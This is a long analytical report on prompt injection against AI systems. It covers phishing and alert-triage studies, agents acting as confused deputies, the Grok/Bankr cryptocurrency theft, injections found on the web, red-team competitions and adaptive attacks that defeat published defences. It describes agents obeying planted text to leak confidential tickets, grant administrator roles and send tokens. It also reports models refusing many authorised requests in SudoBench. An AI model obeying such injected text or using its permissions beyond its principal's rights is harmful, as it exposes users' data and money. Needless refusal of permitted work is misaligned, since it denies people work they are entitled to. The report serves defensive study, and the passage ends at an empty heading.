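False explanations also worked best in a test on websites. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) asked models to identify phishing pages, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. The owner of a phishing page controls everything on it, including text that visitors cannot see. The researchers imitated the login pages of ten well-known brands and planted each of 25 messages in each of eight places, making 2,000 pages. GPT-5, the best of the four models, recognised every page as phishing when the pages contained no planted text.

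| Attack success rate on GPT-5 | Imitation pages | Real phishing pages |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Detailed instructions | 10.1% | 20.9% |
| The researchers' own defence | 0.3% | 8.9% |

The second column covers 225 altered copies of 25 real phishing pages. The researchers used only three kinds of attack on these pages, including the two that were most effective at changing the models' judgement, so the higher rates do not necessarily mean that real pages are harder to judge. The most effective attack was a claim that the page belonged to a training exercise or a research project. With simple instructions, it succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 on the imitation pages.

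Koide and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the model refused to answer or returned a result that software could not read. This makes sense for a fully automatic scanner, because it might let the page through. A team that sent every unreadable result to a person would have a lower attack success rate than the one in the table.

The defence marked the page's content as untrusted, checked the format of the answer and gave the model a list of the brands' real web addresses. The list probably helps because the attacker cannot change it. But on 250 legitimate websites, the defence made the small open model Gemma 3 27B raise false alarms 25.2% of the time, compared with 6.5% under simple instructions. GPT-5's rate stayed near 1%.

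### Attacks that models miss anyway

An intruder may not need prompt injection to go unnoticed. When Canale let the two Gemini models close alerts without an attacker trying to influence them, the models removed about 90% of the false alarms. But of the 39 attacks that earlier software had detected, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12, and the smaller model closed every alert for 17.

Tsegai and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network and gave the model 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks. The model could search the logs before deciding. They tried five common ways of organising its work, such as having it review its own answer or taking a majority vote across several investigations. With each one, the model dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Nearly all of these alerts concerned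 someone scanning a website for weaknesses, which is less serious than a break-in.

Many of the mistakes followed a search that found nothing. In four of the five set-ups, the model dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned no records. It apparently took an empty result to mean the alert was harmless, when it may just have searched in the wrong place. Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third decides, with stricter requirements for closing an alert than for passing it on. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. However, nobody tried to deceive the system, and two agents that read the same false explanation might both believe it, as happened with the medical teams in *The Model Knows Better*.

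These error rates make it hard to tell whether injection caused a particular failure. They also reduce what an intruder gains from injection, since a model that already misses two attacks in five will often close the alert anyway. Injection probably becomes more useful to intruders as models get better at triage, because the models would otherwise detect more of their attacks.

Closing one alert also does not always hide an attack. An intruder who steals a password, logs in and copies files may trigger a separate alert at each step. A fuller version of Canale's system sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, bypassing the model. There, the simulated attacker tried to get an alert closed in each of seven attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but each attack had raised another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven cases are too few to establish a rate,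 but they show why hiding an attack that leaves several traces is harder than the single-entry experiments suggest.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described an access-control failure involving a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept statistics about its own use and where the company also stored its billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user, who didn't have permission to write to the billing file, named it as the output file, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

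Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, and David C applies the term to language models. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem by four conditions: the person lacks a right, the program has it, the person sends the program a request, and the program uses the right as a result. Nobody needs to steal a password or bypass a permission check, because the deputy has the right and therefore passes every check.

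In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it answers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies several ways agents differ from older deputies (programs that act on others' behalf). An agent's decision depends on everything in its context and can vary between runs. The request may also arrive by indirect injection, so the person whose rights the agent uses may not know a request was made.

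Models can affect access decisions in two ways, which need different remedies. A company may ask a model to judge whether a request is legitimate. Or the model may have permissions for some other job, such as sorting support tickets, and an attacker may get it to use them. There is less evidence on either than on alerts.

### When the model judges the request

A person who asks for a password reset cannot log in, so the help desk must identify them another way. Fraudsters already exploit this by phoning human staff and pretending to be locked-out employees. A model that decides based on a conversation can be fooled by the same lies and by direct injection. If ordinary software sends a code to the phone number on file and resets the password only when it gets the code back, an attacker can't get a reset just by persuading the model. The same applies to customers recovering an account.

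Requests for extra permissions usually include a written reason. An employee might say that she needs the payroll files for an audit and that her manager has agreed. She is the right source for her reason, but not for her manager's consent. Canale's results include false explanations of this kind that changed the models' labels. One cited a ticket number as justification. The results do not show how often a model would grant access on this basis, because the models were only closing alerts.

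*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models can tell who is entitled to what. It used 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contained the same request, such as sending a client's contact list to a colleague, but the request was authorised in only one. In some pairs, the difference was whether the user had permission. In others, the request came from a document, and the difference was whether a verified colleague or an unverified outsider had written it. A model passed a pair only if it carried out the authorised request and not the other, so always agreeing or always refusing would score zero.

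The researchers first tested ten leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without information about permissions or authors. The models passed 5.8% of the pairs and carried out both requests in 55%. The low score reflects missing information more than bad judgement, because without that information the two requests in each pair looked identical, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof. Even the best strategy, carrying out each request with a 50% chance, would pass only about 25% of the pairs.

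When the software told the models what the user was allowed to do and who had written each document, the pass rate rose to 49%. The models still failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests. When they gave a reason, it was most often that they considered the material too sensitive. If the software had blocked every unauthorised action, the pass rate would have been 63%. The 14-point difference comes from pairs in which a model carried out both the authorised and the unauthorised request, so even with this information, the models carried out at least 14% of the unauthorised requests.

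An access desk that used such a model would grant access to some people who had no right to it and refuse many who did. A company might respond to the refusals by telling the model to be more helpful, which could easily lead it to let in more unauthorized people. The agents in SudoBench sent files and messages, though, and none reset a password or approved a new role. Each scenario also ran only once per model in each condition.

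### When the model merely holds the permission

In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a disclosure about ServiceNow, whose software many large organisations use to handle support tickets. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, had set up a test with two users, an administrator and someone who could create tickets but not read anyone else's.

According to AppOmni, the junior user put an instruction in the description of a new ticket. The administrator then asked an AI agent to categorise that ticket. The agent could not carry out the planted instruction alone, so it recruited a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the new ticket, where the junior user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a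 user the administrator role and to send records out by email.

ServiceNow's access rules blocked the junior user from opening the confidential ticket directly, so no model had to decide whether that user could read it. But the agents ran with the rights of the person who started them, in this case the administrator, so the same rules allowed them to open it. A model that was better at judging access requests might not have helped, because nobody had presented this as an access request.

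ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks. The reply is accurate in that no permission check failed. Customers can also change the settings that made the attack possible, for example by requiring a person to approve sensitive actions or by separating powerful agents from those that read tickets. But by default, the software grouped agents into teams and let them find one another, and AppOmni notes that many administrators do not know this. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it has an interest in publicising the danger. It describes a test and does not mention any real victims.

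David C's principle that a model should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it reads suits this case well, though it is difficult to apply to a loan application. An agent needs very few privileges to categorise a ticket, and if the agent had dropped to the junior user's privileges when it read the description, it could not have opened the confidential ticket.

#### Agents that cannot tell who is asking

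In some agent software, the model cannot apply this kind of restriction. Siu and colleagues inspected the code of four related open-source systems, including OpenClaw, which connects a language model to chat channels and software tools. None of the four gave the model a reliable identifier for a message's sender or a list of what the sender was allowed to do. Once a system had accepted a message, the model could not distinguish the user's instructions from those in a document it had read.

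OpenClaw's developers made this choice deliberately. Their security policy describes the software as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, and they closed a report about the behaviour without planning a change. The choice is reasonable for a person who runs the assistant alone, but not for a company that connects it to a shared channel where colleagues with different rights can all post messages.

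#### Agents that repair systems

Logs can also carry instructions to an agent that has permission to make changes. Eye Security found that outsiders could insert text into the logs of OpenClaw, an AI agent that may read its own logs when troubleshooting itself. The developers fixed this before the security company published its findings. In the company's sandbox test, the agent detected the planted text and issued a warning.

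Other models are more vulnerable. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to debugging agents that could run commands to repair a fault. Shah ran each of 32 attacks five times on each of eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, while Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, ran it in 86.2% of attempts. When Shah told the agents not to repair faults, most models stopped running planted commands altogether, but the Llama model, which still had permission to make changes, ran them 30% of the time.

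## What real attackers have done so far

Researchers choose their own targets and don't need to make money from an attack, so their results say little about how often criminals use prompt injection or succeed with it. The public evidence comes in four grades:

1. A laboratory test, in which researchers attack a system they set up themselves.
2. A flaw in a live product, in which researchers make an attack work on software that people use. Examples include bunq's assistant, Doctronic's chatbot and ServiceNow's agents.
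3. An attempt in the wild, in which somebody outside research plants text where a real system may read it.
4. A confirmed loss, in which a victim loses something of value and there is good evidence that an injection caused it.

A higher grade is closer to real harm but can be less informative in other ways. For example, only a controlled test can give a success rate, because nobody knows how many systems have read a planted web page without following its instructions.

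Researchers keep adding to the first two grades, but there is much less evidence about criminals. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

### Injection tools for sale

In the summer of 2026, reports such as *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) described criminals starting to use indirect injection. These reports drew on research by the email security company Proofpoint, whose *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that put injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions to the tools started at about $150 a month.

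Most of the sample attacks tried to make an AI assistant hand over files or passwords. These were action attacks, so they provide little evidence about whether criminals are trying to influence decisions about loans or security alerts. One PDF was aimed at an agent that scans attachments, but its instructions were to steal spreadsheets, not to pass the file as safe. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the text, given its position in the file.

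An advertisement shows that a seller hopes to find buyers, but not that the tool works or that anyone has used it. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and says criminals have attacked AI systems less than many security leaders expected. In November, Underhill still noted in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that the company had not established that exploitation was widespread. Proofpoint's restrained assessment is more believable because it sells protection against such attacks.

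### Planted text on the open web

One of the first large searches for real injections covered 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about them. They found injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Two further sources, which index servers that ordinary web searches may miss, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

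Few of these injections would interest the police. The table gives the main aims, and one injection can have several.

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Fill the model's output with rubbish | 8,469 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Promote a product or other content | 1,040 |
| Force a positive review | 502 |
| Promote a job candidate | 48 |
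| Steal data | 13 |

Many website owners were evidently trying to keep AI systems away from their content. The injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, but models obeyed 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure.

Google ran a similar search and had Gemini and human reviewers check the matches. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that most of the people who wrote the injections "seemed to be running experiments or pranks". Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the starting number may have been small.

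Some attackers did try to get money. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes web pages that tried to make agents buy running shoes, take out a subscription or send $5,000 to a stranger's account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns, one of which disguised a payment scam as software documentation. These were probably not pranks, because the attackers had put effort into raising their sites' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them.

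#### What the searches could miss

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections were direct commands to the model to abandon its task, but they were bound to find mostly those because they had searched for phrases typical of such commands. The false explanations that fooled Gemini 4 in Canale's tests contained no such phrases, so web searches may be picking up the crudest attacks and missing the most effective ones.

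The searches also covered only public pages, so they missed private documents such as loan files, medical notes and server logs. Google's search also left out social media. Attempts may be much more common in documents whose authors expect an AI to judge them. In the résumé study by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, about one file in 100 contained hidden text. Most of that text gave no instructions, so the figure isn't directly comparable with one web page in 124,000, but it is far higher.

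### Attempts to sway an AI judge

The clearest criminal attempt at a verdict attack was a web page that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. It tried to get past the kind of AI check that companies carrying advertisements can use to reject scams. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 injection attempts, most of them invisible to a shopper, including a false claim that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement.

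Unit 42 found the attempt in the page's text but does not know whether it worked. A heading in its article calls the case a real-world "bypass", but the team writes in the text below that it knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use. The page's author had labelled the hiding techniques in the code, as someone still experimenting might.

Getting past content checks made up 9.5% of the attacker aims Unit 42 recorded across the web, behind producing irrelevant output (28.6%) and destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 had little information about which techniques succeed, so it rated each attempt by the harm that success would cause. A page rated critical may therefore never have affected anything.

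Scientists have also tried to manipulate AI-assisted peer review, in which a journal or conference referee uses a model to help assess a paper. Unit 42 cites a July 2025 report in the *Guardian* about researchers who had hidden text in their papers to get favourable reviews. Anyone can find such text in a public paper, but its effect is much harder to establish. The referee may not have used AI, and a model that praised the paper might have done so without the hidden text. Checking this would require giving the same model the paper with and without the text, and referees' records of their AI use are seldom public.

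### Thefts from cryptocurrency agents

The best-documented loss involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok had a wallet because Bankr, a service whose AI agent makes cryptocurrency payments on request, automatically creates one for every X account that interacts with it. On 4 May 2026, an attacker used a coded post to get Grok to publish a reply containing a payment order. Bankr's agent treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000.

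The public blockchain record proves that the tokens moved. The evidence that an injection caused the transfer is weaker, since it consists of surviving posts and statements by Bankr's developer. The attacker's original post had disappeared before CryptoSlate could examine it. Still, the account is more credible because the developer admitted an embarrassing mistake. An earlier version of the agent had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the protection was missing after a rewrite. Bankr has since added a stronger block.

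The attacker returned about 80% of the money, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes the remaining 20% as disputed. By CryptoSlate's valuation, that 20% was worth about $31,000 to $40,000.

Two public registers also list the theft but add little confirmation. The summary in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) is AI-generated, and the AI Incident Database entry lists two news reports.

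#### Two less certain cases

On 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its customers' wallets, and it promised to reimburse the victims. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* quotes Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, who thought the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's agent. But AMBCrypto reports that Bankr told victims the attacker might have their private keys. A thief with a private key can empty a wallet without deceiving any AI, so the cause of the breach remains unconfirmed.

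It is unclear how much the attacker stole and whether prompt injection was the method. Yu Xian found $440,000 in three wallets linked to the attacker, but some of that money may have come from elsewhere. AMBCrypto puts the victims' losses at $150,000.

The other case is from March 2025, when AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent away 55 ether, worth about $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the attacker had broken into the dashboard that controls the agent. This is closer to stealing a password than to prompt injection, because the agent is meant to obey its own dashboard. The OECD's entry, *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), mentions "malicious prompts", so the incident could be miscounted as prompt injection.

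Some web pages also describe much larger losses at named banks and investment funds but give no source. A loss of that size at a bank would normally appear in a company filing, an official record or an established news report, and without such a record the figure is not evidence that the attack happened.

### Why the record is so thin

There seems to be no public case in which an injection demonstrably changed a real loan decision, a diagnosis or the handling of a security alert. Two explanations are plausible, and they have very different implications for how much to spend on defences.

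One possible explanation is that criminals have little reason to switch to prompt injection while deceiving people still works so well. Proofpoint favours this explanation but calls it speculation. Cryptocurrency thieves do have other methods. Fortune (2026) counts 207 attacks on cryptocurrency in six months, including one in which thieves guessed recovery phrases that a brand of hardware wallet had generated badly. Even criminals who exploit interest in AI may not attack a model. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes thieves who tricked people with a fake trading agent that installed password-stealing software.

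The other explanation is that manipulated decisions go unnoticed or unreported. The cause of a bad loan or a wrongly closed alert is seldom obvious, and a company that does find an injection has little commercial reason to announce it. If so, cryptocurrency dominates the confirmed losses partly because anyone can watch money move on a public blockchain, while outsiders can't see a bank's loan files.

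The lack of known cases is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if attacks are likely to become public. Suppose half of all thefts by hijacked payment agents become public. The chance of hearing about none of five such thefts would be only 3% (0.5⁵), so having heard of none would be good evidence that there had been very few. If only 1% of manipulated loan decisions become public, the chance of hearing about none of 100 is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). The 50% and 1% rates are invented, but thefts are more likely to become public because people notice missing money much sooner than a bad judgement. The lack of known cases therefore suggests that there have been few thefts, but it is weak evidence either way about manipulated decisions.

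Banks, hospitals and security teams hold most of the data that could settle whether hidden text has changed real decisions. They could begin by searching stored files for such text, as the résumé study did. If they found any, they could remove it and have the same model judge the case again several times, since a model's answers can vary. If the decision usually changed, the hidden text had probably affected the original one. An institution can run this test only if it has kept everything the model read and can still run the same version of the model.

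A search for hidden text would miss a plausible lie written in visible text. An institution could look for such lies by taking a random sample of approved loans or closed alerts and checking the claims that mattered against records the applicant or intruder could not have written. For example, a security team could ask the named administrator whether the "authorised repair" took place. If large samples contained almost no such lies, attackers would probably be using other methods. If the lies were common, and removing them changed the model's decisions, attacks would have been succeeding unnoticed.

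## How well current models resist, and how that is measured

Published attack success rates against leading models in 2026 range from zero to more than 90%, sometimes for the same model. Most of this spread comes from how testers count successes and how much freedom they give the attacker.

### Attempts, scenarios and moving targets

A scenario is one situation with one goal for the attacker, such as getting an assistant that reads suppliers' emails to pay a false invoice. Testers usually attack each scenario many times. The success rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that work. The success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works.

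An attack's success rate per attempt can differ widely from its success rate per scenario, which is the share of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose testers attack ten scenarios 100 times each and succeed 50 times. The rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario is 10% if all 50 successes came in one scenario, and 100% if each scenario had five. The rate per attempt is more useful to a bank worried about thousands of applicants who each try once, but the rate per scenario matters more if one attacker can keep trying.

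Tests also differ in whether the attacker can adapt. A static test uses a fixed set of known attacks, so it is easy to repeat and compares models fairly, but the attacks become outdated and developers can train models against them. In an adaptive test, such as Canale's on the Gemini models, the attacker can revise the attack between tries.

### A public competition to hijack agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition with government institutes from Britain and the United States and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, for prizes totalling $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools in fields such as finance and healthcare, agents that wrote code, and agents that operated a computer through its screen.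 Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, and usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it to the user.

The attacks worked 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with 0.5% of attacks succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least, with 8.5%. Excluding four scenarios from a trial round, participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

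These rates are the share of attempts that succeeded. Participants could look at the response, adjust the attack and try again, and every try counted. A rate of 0.5% therefore means roughly one success per 200 tries, and the share of attackers who eventually succeeded could be higher.

Participants could also read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a fraudster would lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks within a single exchange. But the agent got only one turn, which ruled out longer attacks, and most models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

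More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a difficult science exam, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than general ability.

After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who can practise on the strongest model will therefore probably find an attack that works on most others. Of all the rerun attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

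### What repeated attempts add up to

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.5%, an attacker who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). People often use this calculation to argue that any success rate above zero is too high.

Real attempts are not independent. Participants in the competition made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or some 324 per scenario. At 0.5% each, independent attempts would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, not 13. (Part of the difference arises because participants did not spread their efforts evenly.)

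Two of Anthropic's own tests show more clearly that repeating an attack raises its chance of success less than it would if the attempts were independent. VentureBeat reports that in one test, from February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach the higher figure. For the other test, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an automated attacker that tried each of 40 coding scenarios 200 times and succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. Nine scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, although each would have had only about a four-in-a-billion chance of doing so if the attempts had been independent.

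Successful attacks cluster because a weakness tends to belong to a particular situation. An attacker can exploit it repeatedly there, but repeated attempts achieve little elsewhere. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to a bank's own risk. The bank's invoice checker may behave like one of the nine scenarios that resisted attack or like one that failed constantly, and only testing that checker can show which.

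Clustering of successful attacks is less reassuring when there are many attackers. If 10,000 applicants each try once, in workflows where the average success rate is 0.5%, the expected number of successes is about 50, whether they are spread evenly or all occur in one branch's workflow.

### Defences that held until somebody adapted

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using methods chosen for each. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

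Their main tool was a program that proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack accordingly. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

| Defence | What it does | Success rate, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
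| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Filters out suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Static attacks had succeeded only about 1% of the time against the defences in the first row and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The filters failed partly because many successful texts looked like ordinary office procedure. A filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate material.

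The exact percentages may overstate the risk to a company, because the program that beat the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which a loan applicant would not have, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. But the 76% success rate against MELON required no knowledge of the defence. In a related contest, more than 500 people collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the program broke 69% of them.

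In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. Attackers also need less skill than they used to. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, ordinary AI coding assistants read the code of three defences and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

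A case from August 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming agent, which automatically checks whether an action is safe enough to take without asking the user. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested this check on 72 scenarios, ten times each, without one successful injection. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for the check and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries. Both results can be correct, because zero successes in 720 runs is good evidence about those 72 scenarios but very weak evidence about a new one designed to defeat the check.

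Other evidence suggests that current models can resist prompt injection. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The assistant's instructions explicitly named the forbidden actions, which is easier to do for an assistant guarding one secret than for one evaluating a business plan. Still, the attempts came from real people using different approaches, and an agent from 2023 would probably have failed quickly.

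Filters are still worth having. Nasr and colleagues consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers, and most of the injections found in the searches of the open web were crude.

### Training models to resist

The most direct defence is to show a model many injections during training and reward it for continuing the user's task. Meta SecAlign was trained this way on attacks prepared in advance, and it failed against new ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had already seen this problem with image classifiers. Training made those classifiers more resistant only when a program kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and then only to the kinds of attack the program could produce.

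OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for finding injections that worked, and then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red. One kind of direct injection that GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Indirect injection has proved harder to train away than direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, by OpenAI's August figures, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, which implies success rates of 0.01%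 and 2.87%. For a bank or hospital, the indirect figure is usually the relevant one because the documents the model reads come from outside.

The direct figure for GPT-5.6 also flatters the model somewhat, since the attacks came from the same program that had helped to train it. A test with somebody else's attacks is more informative. The security company PromptArmor took professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a strategy, and planted injections modelled on attacks it had found in real products. The goals included stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives these shares of test cases in which an attack succeeded, with five tries:

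| Developer | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 31.4% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.4% |

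PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming numbers and set out to find attacks that work on leading models, but that interest doesn't explain the very large differences between models. A developer can improve a lot in one generation, as xAI did between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with freely downloadable weights, did worse than its predecessor.

### Anthropic's figures and the fallback model

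Anthropic publishes more detail than most developers. Its card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026 and since replaced by Fable 5.2, covers several kinds of test, including a static benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks collected in its competitions. Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 1.0% when the attacker had 15. With 15 attempts, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time, and most of the others failed between 24% and 53%.

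Anthropic warns against relying on fixed attacks like these and also reports harder tests. The filter in this table inspects incoming material for injections. In the browser test, a second safeguard also checked the agent's proposed actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts, no filter | Scenarios, no filter | Attempts, filter | Scenarios, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
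| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The attacker had ten tries at each browsing scenario and 200 at each of the others. The browsing attacks were static, since testers had developed them against an older model, so the zero should be read with the same caution as the one for Claude Code. The 0.07% for computer use, or two successes in 2,800 attempts, is more impressive because the attacker was adaptive.

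The filter stopped more than three quarters of the stronger coding attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But with 200 tries, the attacker still got through in 36 of 40 scenarios, only two fewer than without the filter. A filter like this helps against people who try once, but much less against someone who can keep trying.

#### Who was answering

The stronger coding attacker succeeded only against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers some requests in place of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is good enough at hacking that Anthropic screens requests to it for dangerous cybersecurity content and passes any that look suspicious to Opus 4.8. In this test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826, and none of the attacks on those succeeded.

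The attacks must therefore have succeeded in almost nine out of ten of the attempts the older model handled. The 56.87% figure combines two very different rates and is close to neither. The zero for Fable 5.1 may slightly overstate its resistance, because the screening could have sent the most aggressive attacks to the older model and left Fable 5.1 with milder ones. But screening does not guarantee a zero, since Anthropic reports that Opus 5 and Fable 5, which also hand over some requests, sometimes failed when they answered themselves.

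Including this handover greatly changes the published figures. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Fable 5's rate in coding was 0.41% in Anthropic's June card. In the September card, the same model's rate was 9.70%, with Opus 4.8 answering 99% of the requests. The handover cannot fully explain the increase, because Opus 4.8's own rate in the June card was only 2.09%. The test must also have become harder, or some setting must have changed, and anyone comparing two cards would need to know which.

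Fable 5 seldom hands over to the older model in everyday use. Data Science Dojo cites Anthropic's estimate that it does so in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Handovers may be more common for security teams, because their alerts are full of break-in attempts and malicious code that might set off the screening. If so, an intruder's activity would make it more likely that the weaker model assesses it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in alert triage.

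### Is the problem nearly solved?

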